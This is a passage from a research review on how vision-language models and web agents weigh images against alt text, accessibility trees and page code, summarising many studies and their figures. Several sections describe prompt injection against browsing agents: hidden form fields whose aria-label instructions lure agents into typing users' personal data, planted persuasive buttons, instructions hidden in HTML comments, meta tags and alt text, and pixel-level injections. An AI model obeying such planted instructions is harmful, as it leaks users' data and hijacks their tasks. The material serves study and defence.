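Labels are also often missing. According to *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (2026), in the newer of two collections of Android app screens, about 43% of the elements that need a description have none. For input controls, the figure is 73%. Some of the unlabelled elements are decorative, and a screen reader can sometimes announce nearby text instead, so the share of real gaps is lower. An agent that relied on labels alone would probably miss useful content in apps and on websites, although these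 figures cover only apps.

### Screenshot, page code or accessibility tree

web.dev's *Build agent-friendly websites*, a guide from Google, lists three main ways for an agent to view a page: screenshots, raw HTML and the accessibility tree. The same page can look very different in each. In *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025), a form field labelled "Total Weight (kg)" takes up more than 100 lines of HTML but only two entries in the tree. The entries give the heading and the text box, each with its label and a reference number, and the agent uses the number to type into the box.

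For an image, the accessibility tree normally contains the word "image" and the alt text. Browsers normally leave an image out of the tree if its alt text is empty. The HTML also includes the file name and the developers' comments, which never enter the tree. An agent that reads the HTML can therefore encounter instructions in both comments and alt text, while an agent that reads only the tree can encounter only those in alt text.

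Vardanyan, who founded a browser-agent company, recommends combining the tree with occasional screenshots. Screenshots alone caused errors on calendars with cells only 24 pixels wide. Using only the tree fails when buttons have no labels, or when an open dialog covers buttons that the tree still lists. Applications such as Google Sheets and Figma also draw much of their content on a canvas, which does not expose individual elements to the tree.

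Kang and colleagues observed the effect of such differences when they tested six agents on a site with a button that appeared only when the mouse pointer was over a panel. Only Browser Use and AutoGen clicked it, and both read the page's structure. Skyvern, which combines screenshots with a shortened list of page elements, did not click it, possibly because the list left out the hidden button.

Google's *Accessibility for agents* warns developers that missing labels can stop both blind users and agents from completing a task. This is advice, not a measurement, and it doesn't show how much weight a model gives alt text when it also has the image.

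### A badge with two energy ratings

Suppose an online shop sells a fridge and shows its energy rating only in a badge image. The badge reads "Energy class C", but its alt text is "Energy class A", left over from an older fridge. A customer wants to know the rating.

| Reader | What it receives about the badge | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted customer | The picture | C |
| Blind customer with a screen reader | The alt text, as speech or braille | A |
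| Agent using screenshots | The picture, perhaps shrunk | C, if the letter is still legible |
| Agent reading the HTML | The alt text and the file name | A |
| Agent reading the accessibility tree | An image named "Energy class A" | A |
| Agent using a screenshot and the tree | Both | A or C, or a report of the conflict |

If an agent answers A, a sighted customer could catch the mistake by looking at the badge, but a blind customer would hear the same wrong rating from the screen reader and have no reason to doubt it.

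With a screenshot agent, the blind customer would hear A from the page's alt text and C from the agent, which reads the picture. For this customer, the alt text is the human view of the badge, while the model and the sighted customer both see the picture. The agent is correct in this case only because the shop updated the picture. If the shop had corrected the alt text but not the picture, the screen reader would give the right rating and the screenshot agent the wrong one.

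The alt text could also differ for a good reason. If the badge links to the fridge's data sheet, "Energy data sheet" would be a sensible alt text. An agent that reads only the tree would not find the rating there, and it should open the link instead of guessing.

### False page text beside a correct screenshot

No published study seems to have changed only an image's alt text and measured the effect on a browsing agent's answers. In the closest test, *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a screenshot together with page text that contradicted it.

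The researchers collected mismatches from 38 live websites. In some, the visible text differed from the aria-label, an attribute that names an element for screen readers. In others, it differed from the title attribute, which browsers usually display when the pointer rests on an element. The remaining cases were clocks, tickers and counters. For these, the researchers captured the page code, waited for the value to change and then took the screenshot.

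The table shows how often four open models chose the value from the page code instead of the one on the screen.

| Model | Different aria-label | Different title | Outdated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2% | 3% | 38% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 2% | 1% | 76% |
| InternVL3-8B | 5% | 2% | 88% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 2% | 8% | 45% |

With only the screenshot, the models answered 94% to 96% of these questions correctly, so misreading the screenshot does not explain the outdated answers. Zhang and colleagues point out that the aria-labels and titles mostly described an element in different words, whereas an outdated value was a plausible answer to the question. "Energy class A" is an attribute, like an aria-label, but it is also a plausible answer, like an outdated clock time, so the results don't show whether a model would follow the attribute or the image when reading the badge.

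The outdated values came from only 42 cases on 11 sites, and the researchers created the delay themselves, so the test doesn't measure how often such conflicts arise in normal use. Models rather than people seem to have checked the correct answers for the live websites.

In another test, Zhang and colleagues edited the code of 120 saved web elements so that it contradicted the screenshot. In one case, the screenshot showed a control labelled "Reservations", but the code gave "Budget Truck", a phrase from elsewhere on the page. GPT-5.4 chose the false text in 55% of cases, although it was right 93% of the time with the screenshot alone. Two people given both screenshots and code for a mixed sample of the study's conflicts followed the code only 3% of the time.

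Pictures without words were harder to override. When the code described an icon or switch in a phone app as a text label, GPT-5.4 followed the picture in 96% of cases. False alt text might therefore be less likely to override a badge with a leaf symbol than one with a printed rating. But the test question was about the type of control, and results could differ for questions about what a symbol means.

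The way an agent clicks also strongly affected whether it followed a false label. In live tests, the researchers swapped the labels in the code and asked agents to click an element with a particular label. General VLMs that chose from a numbered list of elements followed the false label in 80% to 100% of cases. Two specialised models that gave screen coordinates, UGround and Aguvis, did so in 2% to 7%.

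Zhang and colleagues define the correct answer as the one shown on the screen. This works for a clock, but it would count an agent as correct for following the badge's picture over its alt text, even if the picture were out of date and the alt text accurate. A blind customer can perceive only the alt text.

### Whether a screenshot protects an agent

If an agent receives both the tree and a screenshot, the screenshot might help it recognise planted text. Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a small, relevant comparison in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*. They planted persuasive text with a button or link in copies of six popular websites, and counted an attack as successful if the agent clicked it.

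In the main tests, agents saw only the accessibility tree. On average, 25% of attacks succeeded across six models, from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1. To check that leaving out screenshots made little difference, Korgul and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash both ways on a copy of Google Calendar. The attack succeeded in 8.7% of 104 trials with the tree alone and in 10.5% of 105 trials with a screenshot added.

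The difference is not statistically significant, but the test was too small to rule out a useful effect. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of 6 percentage points to an increase of 10. The agent also rarely completed its ordinary task, succeeding in only 12.5% of trials with the tree and 8.6% with both. Other models and websites could give different results.

The comparison also provides little evidence about false alt text, because the screenshot did not contradict the tree. The planted instructions replaced ordinary text on the page, such as the location of a calendar event, so they appeared in both.

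### Instructions in hidden attributes

Invisible text is a better test of whether a screenshot matters. In *EIA*, Liao, Mo and colleagues (2024) attacked SeeAct, an agent framework that first plans an action from the screenshot alone, then uses the screenshot and the page code to find the right element. They added invisible form fields with misleading instructions to saved websites and tested 177 steps in which the agent had to enter personal information.

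With GPT-4V, the agent typed the information into the false field in up to 70% of steps when that field copied the real one and carried its instruction in an aria-label. When the false field was in a separate form, the average success rate over all positions was 44% with the instruction in an aria-label and 45% with it in the element's text. For a 72-billion-parameter LLaVA model, the averages were 22% and 35%, so the effectiveness of attributes varied by model.

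When the planted field was invisible, the attack never made the agent reveal the user's whole request. SeeAct chooses what to type in its planning step, using a screenshot that did not show the field. When Liao and colleagues made the planted text slightly visible, at 20% opacity, up to 16% of these attacks on GPT-4V succeeded. This is good evidence that the agent had been protected because its planning step did not receive the page's code. GPT-4V is now an old model, so these rates may not apply to current agents.

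Liao and colleagues note that agents need aria-labels to understand what many form fields are for, so ignoring all such attributes would be a poor solution.

In *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, Verma and Yadav (2025) planted instructions in about 140 web pages. On each page, they hid the instructions in one of eight places, chosen at random from a list that included alt text and aria-labels. They then asked two language models to summarise the pages from the HTML and the visible text. The instructions affected 41 summaries by Llama 4 Scout and 22 by Gemma 9B.

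Verma and Yadav's abstract lists alt text among the hidden elements that can manipulate a model, but their results don't support this. Meta tags, comments, transparent text and hidden scripts account for every success in both counts (41 and 22), so none came from alt text. Alt text might still work sometimes. If it was used on an eighth of the pages, or about 18, a true success rate of up to about 15% could still produce no successes.

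*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) found instructions aimed at AI models in alt attributes on real websites, as well as 356 in HTML comments and 221 in meta tags. These findings show that some site owners or attackers hope such instructions will work, but not whether agents obey them.

Sighted people usually see an image without its alt text, but screen readers read the alt text aloud. If an attacker put an instruction there, a blind customer could notice it when a sighted customer would not.

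### Alt text written by a model

Programs can now fill in missing alt text. *Automated LLM-Based Accessibility Remediation* (2026) describes a tool that finds images without descriptions, asks GPT-4o for a concise one suitable for a screen reader and puts it in the alt attribute. This can give blind visitors information the page previously lacked, but it can also produce the wrong kind of text, such as "A red bus" for a logo that should be labelled "Home".

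A mistake in this text can mislead later readers, because nothing in the attribute shows that a model wrote it. Suppose the fridge's badge has no alt text, and GPT-4o writes some but misreads the C as a G. An agent that reads the tree would then report G as the shop's stated rating. An agent that also has a screenshot might misread the badge the same way and become more confident in the wrong rating because the alt text agrees.

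Agreement is useful evidence only if one reading can be wrong when the other is right. Suppose each model misreads one badge in ten. Both will be wrong on about 1 badge in 100 if their mistakes are unrelated, but on 10 in 100 if the agent uses the same model and repeats its mistakes. Two different models would probably fall in between, since both may misread the same small or blurred letters.

No published study seems to have measured how often an agent treats machine-written alt text as independent confirmation. A researcher could test this by having one model write alt text for a set of badges, then asking a second model about the badges with and without that text. The important cases would be those where the second model reads the badge correctly without the alt text but repeats the first model's mistake with it.

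The same mistakes can also enter training data. Collections of captioned web images such as LAION took their captions from alt text, so a new collection made the same way would include alt text written by earlier models. A model trained on it could learn the earlier models' errors as if people had written them.

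## Which source a model follows when image and text conflict

An agent that receives a badge showing "Energy class C" with the alt text "Energy class A" has to choose one or report the conflict. Researchers study this choice by giving a VLM an image that supports one answer and text that supports another, then checking which answer it gives. Early experiments suggested that VLMs usually follow the text, but more recent ones found that the same model may follow the text in one task and the image in another.

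### Three questions about one conflict

Suppose a VLM receives a picture of a bus timetable that shows the last departure at 22:40, along with OCR text that gives it as 23:40. A researcher could use this conflict to test three different abilities.

| Task | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Report what a named source says | What time does the picture show? | 22:40 |
| Answer a question about the world | When does the last bus leave? | Unclear, unless something shows which source is right |
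| Notice the conflict | Do the picture and the text agree? | No |

If an image shows one time for the last bus and the accompanying text gives 23:40, a model that answers "23:40" is wrong when asked what the image shows. The same answer could be right when the question is "When does the last bus leave?", because the image may be out of date. Some studies avoid this ambiguity by asking about the pictured scene, so the image is always right. Others treat neither source as correct and measure only which one the model follows.

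### Text that contradicts the picture

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, tested ten VLMs on 5,500 questions about photographs, documents, mathematical figures and web pages. For all except the web pages, GPT-4o wrote one short description that supported the correct answer and a similar one that supported a wrong answer. A third version of each question came with an unrelated Wikipedia passage. The prompt included a warning that the text might contain errors.

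The researchers asked each question with only the image, with only the text, and with both. They kept the cases where the image and the text led to different answers, and measured how often the model sided with the text when it had both:

text preference ratio = text answers / (text answers + image answers)

If 60 answers match the text, 30 match the image and 10 match neither, the ratio is 60/90, or 67%. The table gives the ratio for seven of the models when the description was false.

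| Model | Photographs | Documents | Mathematical figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 10% | 3% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 18% | 49% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 29% | 37% | 70% |
| GPT-4o mini | 52% | 52% | 80% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 68% | 83% | 68% |
| Claude Haiku | 83% | 48% | 77% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 86% | 88% | 84% |

Deng and colleagues use "blind faith in text" to describe models' tendency to trust text over a conflicting image. LLaVA-NeXT-7B showed this tendency on photographs, following descriptions equally often whether they were true or false. Claude Sonnet's accuracy on photographs, however, was about the same without a description (67%) as with a false one (68%).

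The ratio can also understate the harm because it leaves out answers that match neither source. False descriptions lowered Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on photographs from 86% to 51%, a loss of 35 points, but its ratio was only 29%. If every answer had matched one of the two sources, the loss would have been at most 29 points, so the conflict must also have led the model to give answers that matched neither.

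On the web pages, models had to name a site's brand from a screenshot and HTML containing a different brand's name, as a phishing site might. Molmo-7B-D followed the false HTML in 60% of conflicts, and its accuracy fell from 87% to 41%. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet followed it in about 1%. False code for a single web element misled GPT-5.4 much more often. A brand may be harder to override because its logo and colours appear all over the page.

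### What changes the preference

Deng and colleagues also varied the conditions, mostly using the questions about photographs. The models largely ignored unrelated passages, but passages that shared more words with the question influenced them more, even when those passages were unrelated to the picture. This matters for applications that search a document collection and add the closest matches to the prompt.

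Phi-3.5 followed the text more often when it came before the image. Larger models followed the text less often. In the LLaVA-NeXT family, the ratio for false descriptions fell from 86% with 7 billion parameters to 74% with 13 billion and 68% with 34 billion.

Which source a model followed also depended on its certainty, which the researchers estimated from the probability it gave its own answer when it had only one source. When a model was certain of the answer from one source and uncertain of the answer from the other, it tended to follow the first. When it was uncertain of both, it often gave an answer that matched neither source.

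Instructions had little effect. Telling Qwen2-VL-7B to focus on the image instead of the text lowered its average ratio from 16.8% to 14.2%. Training worked much better. After training on 1,000 examples, including some with false or irrelevant text, LLaVA-NeXT-7B answered 71% of questions correctly when given a false description, up from 29%. With a true description, its accuracy fell from 92% to 88%, so it also made slightly less use of helpful text.

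Deng and colleagues suggest that VLMs favour text because they learn from far more text than image-text pairs. They support this with a mathematical argument in which the upper limit on a model's expected error with image-text data is higher when text dominates the training set. A higher limit does not prove that the error itself is higher. The training result shows that a model can unlearn much of the preference, but it does not establish what caused it.

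### A user who insists on the wrong answer

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, tested how models respond when the false text is an argument from the user. Their benchmark, ConText-VQA, has 920 multiple-choice questions about photographs that all 11 tested models had answered correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote messages supporting a tempting wrong option, using four strategies: repeating the claim, giving a seemingly logical argument, claiming expertise and appealing to emotion. One seemingly logical argument, about a photograph of a bird in flight, is that the bird's folded wings and the lack of motion blur prove it is perched.

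After one such message, average accuracy fell from 100% to 51.7%. It started at 100% only because the researchers had removed every question that any of the models got wrong.

The table shows how often five of the models kept the right answer. The last column gives the average when the system prompt also told the model to examine the image carefully and answer based on what the image showed.

| Model | Repetition | Logical argument | Average of all four strategies | Average with the warning |
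|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.9% | 14.0% | 16.3% | 22.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.3% | 10.5% | 27.4% | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.8% | 42.6% | 64.4% | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 26.4% | 79.6% | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.3% | 90.7% | 84.6% | 89.0% |

GPT-4o resisted most of the logical arguments but usually gave in to repetition, which offers no evidence about the picture. It seems to have been deferring to the user more than misjudging the evidence, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that training models to follow instructions may be the cause. ConText-VQA therefore partly measures how readily a model contradicts its user. A model that gives in on this test might still reject a false caption that nobody is defending.

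The researchers turned off the models' thinking modes and required an answer from the listed options, so a model could not reply that the bird was flying but the user seemed to disagree. Thinking might also have helped some models resist the conflicting text.

The test continued for up to four rounds, but the later results are harder to interpret because once a model switched to a wrong answer, the researchers stopped arguing about that question and counted it as wrong in every later round. Accuracy could therefore only fall, and most of the loss came in the first round. Even among the questions InternVL3-8B kept answering correctly, the share it answered with more than 99% confidence fell from 84.9% at the start to 38.8% after four rounds.

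### Making one source harder to read

*Which Source Wins?* (Ghosh, Gupta and Wang, 2026) tested whether VLMs rely less on a source that is hard to read, as a sensible reader would, and whether blurring an image has as much effect as garbling a text. The main experiments used six open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters each.

For the arithmetic conflicts, the researchers paired a picture of one written problem with the typed text of another, so the two led to different answers. The problems came from GSM8K and SVAMP, two collections of school math problems. For the chart conflicts, they paired 229 charts with short written reports that gave a different answer to the same question. They labeled the two sources A and B in the prompt and swapped the labels from one item to the next, so that neither source always had the same label.

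They then varied the legibility of one source at a time across four levels, from clean to heavily degraded, while the other stayed clear. At the worst level, the image was strongly blurred, noisy and low in contrast, or the text had about 35% of its characters deleted or replaced.

### The preference margin

A model's final answer shows only which source won. To detect smaller changes, Ghosh and colleagues compared the probabilities that the model gave to the two possible answers:

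margin = log p(text answer) / n(text) − log p(image answer) / n(image)

Here p is the probability of the whole answer, log is the natural logarithm, and n is the number of tokens (the fragments a model writes) in that answer. Dividing by n reduces the advantage of short answers. The margin is positive when the model scores the text's answer higher and negative when it scores the image's answer higher.

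Suppose a report supports the answer 57 and a chart supports 42, with each digit a separate token. The model might give these probabilities:

| Condition | Probability of 57 (text) | Probability of 42 (image) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sources clear | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| Image degraded | 0.64 | 0.04 | 1.39 |
| Text degraded | 0.04 | 0.64 | −1.39 |

In the top row, the margin is log(0.40)/2 − log(0.10)/2, or −0.46 + 1.15 = 0.69. Blurring the image moves the margin 0.69 towards the text, from 0.69 to 1.39. Garbling the text moves it 2.08 towards the image, from 0.69 to −1.39. The asymmetry is the second shift minus the first, 2.08 − 0.69 = 1.39. A positive asymmetry means that the model reacted more to garbling the text than to blurring the image.

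### The reversal on charts

The table gives the median asymmetry for each model, comparing clean sources with the worst level of legibility.

| Model | GSM8K | SVAMP | Charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idefics3-8B | 3.88 | 6.00 | −2.18 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 1.95 | 3.52 | −1.16 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 1.31 | 3.55 | −0.96 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 1.11 | 1.39 | −1.22 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.62 | 1.23 | −0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.06 | −0.73 | −1.36 |

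On arithmetic, five of the six models reacted more strongly to garbled text than to a blurred image. The sixth, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, reacted almost equally to both on GSM8K and more strongly to the blurred image on SVAMP. On charts, all six reacted more strongly when the image became hard to read.

The reversal remained when Ghosh and colleagues compared each shift with the accuracy a model lost when it had only the degraded source. They made this comparison because the blur might have destroyed more of a chart than the garbling did of a report. The reversal also remained when they replaced the charts with pictures of plain tables containing the same numbers, so it did not require bars or axes.

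Other differences between the two tests could still explain the result. In the arithmetic test, the two sources contain unrelated problems, so the model has to choose a problem as well as an answer, whereas in the chart test both sources address the same question. The margin may also be less informative for arithmetic, because it scores the final answer without any written working. Across the two sets of arithmetic problems, the margin favoured the same source as the model's written answer in 75.4% of usable cases.

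The asymmetry measures how much a model's preference shifts, not which source it prefers overall. On GSM8K, even the most severe blurring moved LLaVA-1.6-7B's margin by a median of only 0.006. Ghosh and colleagues note that several models already favoured the text when both sources were clear. Blurring an image is unlikely to change a model's answer if the model makes little use of the image.

### GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash

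Ghosh and colleagues also tested two newer commercial models on the charts, with reasoning set to its lowest level. The models' APIs do not provide the probabilities needed to calculate the margin, so the researchers counted answers instead.

When the chart was slightly blurred, GPT-5.6-Luna followed the report in 3.5% of the answers that matched one of the sources, and Gemini-3.5-Flash in 14.4%. When the report was slightly garbled, GPT-5.6-Luna followed the chart in 98.5% of these answers, and Gemini-3.5-Flash in 94.3%. Both models followed the report far more often once the chart became much harder to read.

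Degrading the chart had more effect than degrading the report, as it did with the open models. This was almost inevitable because both models already followed the chart nearly every time, so garbling the report could hardly increase that rate. Their initial preference for the chart is more informative than the difference between the two effects.

GPT-5.6-Luna behaved differently on arithmetic, following the typed problem in about 60% and 66% of usable answers in two runs with both sources clear. Like most of the open models, it also reacted more strongly to degraded text than to a degraded image. The comparison uses the 189 of 300 problem pairs that gave usable answers in every condition, and the researchers did not run it on Gemini-3.5-Flash.

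### Whether models trust text

VLMs do not consistently favor text over images. In one study, GPT-5.6-Luna usually followed the text on arithmetic and the image on charts. Many older open models do generally follow the text when they answer questions about photographs and the text states a plausible answer outright.

Which source a model follows depends partly on how difficult the problem is. Megagon Labs' *When Vision-language models get conflicting Information, Which Signal Does It Trust?* describes tests of six VLMs on mathematics, science and spatial relationships. In one test, the models had to find a polynomial's roots, where its curve crosses zero, from an equation and a graph that disagreed about one root. They relied almost entirely on the equation for simple linear equations, but tended to use the graph for polynomials of degree three or four, which are much harder to solve on paper.

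The pattern was similar when models had to decide whether two points in a network were connected. They mostly followed the written description when the network had fewer than ten links, but almost always followed the picture when the network had 32 or more. GPT-4o's choices also matched its own predictions of which source would be easier to use.

This fits Deng and colleagues' finding that models favour the source whose answer they are more certain of. The chart results fit it less well. GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash followed the chart even though the report should have been the easier source, since it stated the relevant figure in words and the models had to find it on the chart. Both models may have treated the chart as the data and the report as a possibly mistaken summary, but the experiment did not test this.

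Following the easier source can be reasonable, but a model that does so may miss a correction in the other source. In the network test, Megagon Labs found that models repeated mistakes they had made with the picture alone, even after receiving a text description that could have corrected them.

### Reporting what the caption says

The studies discussed so far let the model choose a source. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, named the source in the question. They might show a model a picture of a dog with the caption "A photo of a cat", then ask either what was in the image or what the caption said. Each question has one correct answer, so answering from the other source is an error.

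All four models, each with about 7 billion parameters, made more errors when image and caption disagreed, but they did not all favour the text. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision often reported the image when asked about the caption. Qwen2.5-VL tended to report the caption when asked about the image on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures. It reported the image correctly only 34.5% of the time there, compared with 91.7% on the larger photographs of Pascal VOC, possibly because the tiny pictures gave it weaker evidence.

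Hua and colleagues then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict something from a model's internal activations. On Pascal VOC, probes could recover both the pictured object and the object named in the caption, whichever one the question asked about. The models therefore had the right answer available even when they gave the wrong one. This result is only correlational, because a probe cannot show whether the model uses the information the probe recovers.

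The researchers also grouped inputs by the similarity of their internal representations. On Pascal VOC, Qwen2.5-VL's groups matched whichever source the question named. On CIFAR-100, they matched the caption even when the question asked about the image. Across models and tasks, accuracy tended to be higher when the groups matched the requested source more closely (correlation 0.94). This correlation doesn't establish cause either. The representations came from the last layer, just before the model answers, so they may reflect a choice the model has already made.

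### Attention heads that affect the choice

To test which attention heads in Qwen2.5-VL have a causal effect on its answer, Hua and colleagues multiplied the output of individual heads by different amounts. They found some heads that pushed the answer towards the image, some that pushed it towards the caption, and "router" heads that pushed it towards whichever source the question named.

The table shows the model's accuracy after they multiplied the output of one head of each kind by ten.

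| Head amplified | Pascal VOC, image requested | Pascal VOC, caption requested | CIFAR-10, image requested | CIFAR-10, caption requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7% | 86.0% | 34.5% | 98.3% |
| Router head | 95.2% | 92.3% | 44.5% | 98.1% |
| Image head | 96.3% | 55.0% | 47.5% | 90.5% |
| Caption head | 73.5% | 96.3% | 24.8% | 99.3% |

The researchers chose these heads using Pascal VOC, so the CIFAR-10 results are the better test of whether the heads' roles carry over to other pictures. The roles mostly do carry over, but the router head did not help everywhere, and it lowered accuracy by 4.9 points on questions about captions that named a bird's colour.

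Multiplying a head's output by ten shows that the head can influence the answer, but not how much it normally does. Even with the router head amplified, the model got more than half of the CIFAR-10 image questions wrong, so other parts of the model must also affect the answer.

### How a model tells the picture from the caption

To answer from the right source, a model has to track whether information came from the image or the text. Many VLMs receive marker tokens around an image, and a prompt may introduce a caption with the word "Caption". In *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026) tested how much 11 open models rely on such labels by pairing photographs with unrelated captions and asking about one source.

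Selectivity is the share of valid answers that come from the requested source minus the share that come from the other source. If 90% of valid answers come from the requested source and 10% from the other, selectivity is 0.8. A model that ignored the request and picked a source at random would score about 0. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored almost 1, while many smaller models often answered from the wrong source.

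In three of the best models, removing the labels lowered selectivity but did not bring it to zero. Swapping them, so that the caption's label introduced the image and the image's markers introduced the caption, did not reverse the answers. Because the researchers changed the labels directly, these results show that the models use them but also rely on differences between images and text themselves. A probe could separate the two kinds of input perfectly before the language model had processed them, but this alone shows only that the difference was available, not that the model used it.

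Without the labels, the models could still report the picture but did little better than chance on the caption. Changing the labels had little effect when Qwen2.5-VL-32B had to report "the text", but accuracy fell sharply when it had to report "the document". A short sentence is recognizable as text without a label, but only the label identifies it as a document.

In another intervention, Hua and colleagues ran a model with the labels in place and saved its internal representations of the image and caption. They then removed the labels and inserted the saved representations. For captions, selectivity rose from about zero to around 0.6 in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B. The labels had therefore changed how the models represented the caption's own words. They could also make Qwen2.5-VL-32B report the wrong source almost every time by adding numbers trained for this purpose to its representations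 of the labels in early and middle layers.

These results probably matter more when an application adds several texts about one image. Alt text, OCR text and a file name all reach the model as text, so they are harder for it to distinguish than a picture and a caption. The study did not test prompts with several such texts.

### Where pictured text enters the language model

Writing inside a picture complicates this further because it is both text and part of the image. Steinberg and Gal compared how models process pictures with and without their text, and also tested whether the differences affect reading.

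Researchers compared 315 photographs containing text with copies that had the text erased, and calculated the main directions in which a model's activations changed when text was present. They then removed those directions while the model processed other pictures. This lowered accuracy on questions about text in the pictures by an amount that varied by layer, up to 70 percentage points in Qwen3-VL-4B, 44 in Phi-4 and 75 in InternVL3.5-4B. As a control, they repeated the procedure with copies in which they had erased areas without text. Accuracy fell by only 0.1 points, so damage from editing the pictures does not explain the effect.

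This intervention is good evidence that the models use these directions to read pictured text, but the directions may also carry other information. In InternVL3.5-4B, removing one direction at an early layer also cut accuracy on spatial questions from 69% to 25%. The side effects were smaller in Qwen3-VL-4B, where removing text directions from three middle layers lowered spatial accuracy from 81.5% to 79.5%.

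The paper also reports that removing text directions can improve counting, but some of these results differ between its tables. For one change to Qwen3-VL-4B, the figures in one table imply a gain of about 2 points, while another table lists a loss of 3.5.

The most sensitive layer also varied with the kind of picture. In Qwen3-VL-4B, it was layer 18 of 36 for everyday photographs, layer 30 for a general reading test and layer 4 for infographics. A defence that monitors only one layer for instructions written in pictures could therefore miss some of them.

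Steinberg and Gal did not test pictured text that contradicted typed text, so their results do not show which one a model would follow. The arithmetic test by Ghosh and colleagues comes closer to answering this, because its images contained only writing. GPT-5.6-Luna and most of the open models reacted more strongly to changes in the typed problem than to changes in the image.

### Whether models report a conflict

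A model can follow one source and still represent internally that the other disagrees. In the 2025 study by Hua and colleagues, a probe of the models' final layers could identify with nearly 100% accuracy whether a Pascal VOC picture matched its caption. This doesn't show that the models would mention the mismatch or use it to avoid a mistake.

ConText-VQA and the chart test cannot show whether models notice a conflict on their own, because both required a single answer. The chart prompt also stated that the sources conflicted.

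Megagon Labs asked models directly whether they detected a mismatch. GPT-4o recognised conflicts with 87.3% accuracy when a formula and a graph disagreed about which way a curve bends. Smaller models did less well. GPT-4o mini improved when told to analyse the image and text separately before comparing them. The researchers also ran a model once on each source and a third time to compare the answers. GPT-4o reached 81.3% accuracy this way on the network test. No method worked best for every model and task.

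The post does not report how often the models flagged a conflict when the sources agreed. This matters because conflicts may be rare in ordinary use. Suppose 20 of 1,000 images have text that contradicts them. A model that catches 87% of the conflicts but also flags 10% of the other 980 images would give about 17 correct warnings and 98 false ones.

These detection rates probably overstate how often a model would mention a mismatch unprompted, because asking about a mismatch tells the model to look for one. A passenger who only asks when the last bus leaves, for example, gives no such hint.

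There is less evidence about abstention, where a model declines to choose. According to Ghosh and colleagues, the benchmark CMC-Bench (Jasper Kyle Catapang, 2026) varies the type of conflict between images and text and scores models on both accuracy and abstention. They give no results from it.

When sources conflict, a model has more than one possible answer. This differs from the illegible microfilm that Gardella and colleagues used, which offered no answer and on which most of the models they tested failed to abstain.

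Abstaining is not always the best response when image and text conflict. A model asked what time the picture shows should answer "22:40" even if the OCR text reads 23:40. If someone asks when the last bus leaves, the most useful reply gives both times and their sources. A test that accepts only a single answer or a refusal would mark that reply wrong.

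## Detecting and handling disagreement

A model can report that an image and its text disagree only if it receives both versions. When a transparent timetable turns black on its way to the model, or a PDF's text layer replaces the page, the model doesn't receive what the person sees. The software around the model therefore has to help detect these disagreements.

### One rendering for person and model

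An application can show the user the same pixels it sends the model. To do this, it decodes the image once, applies its orientation tag, composites it on a chosen background and shrinks it to the model's input size. Trail of Bits recommends part of this process, previewing the shrunken image. For a PDF, the user and the model would both receive page images, and for a website, a screenshot.

A shared rendering can still be illegible. If the application composites the timetable's black lettering on black, or makes a footnote too small to read, the user can see the fault and upload another copy. This works only if someone looks at the picture, which is unlikely for a 120-page document or for each screenshot an agent takes. The application also has to keep the picture within the provider's size limit. Otherwise the provider may shrink it again, and the model will receive a different picture from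 the one the user saw.

Sharing the pixels removes differences between the two paths, but a model can still read faint letters that a person overlooks, miss shaded writing that people read easily, misread 22:40, or believe a false caption that arrives as separate text. Attackers can also alter pixels in ways meant to escape notice. *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a 66.36% success rate for such an attack against models whose internals the researchers could not access.

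### Drawing untrusted text as a picture

Rendering text as an image can also make a model less likely to obey instructions planted in it. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) gave six VLMs two conflicting instructions, one typed and one in a picture, such as to reply "HELLO" or "GOODBYE". When given only one instruction, each model followed it almost every time, whether it was typed or in a picture. When the two conflicted, the models were between 2 times (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 300 times (Kimi-K2.6) as likely to follow the typed instruction as the one in the picture.

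The Pictionary defence turns all untrusted text, such as emails and the results of an agent's tools, into images of black letters on white, but keeps the user's request as text. It was first tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, with seven fixed attack templates. A second test used attackers who adapted to the defence. These were two automated search methods and seven human experts, who spent 144 hours on it. In this adaptive test, a task counted as successfully attacked if any of the collected attacks worked on it.

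| Model | Fixed attacks, text | Fixed attacks, picture | Adaptive attacks, text | Adaptive attacks, picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0% | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.5% | 0.8% | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 29.2% | 7.7% | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 50.8% | 12.3% | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 90.0% | 49.2% | 100% | 97.8% |

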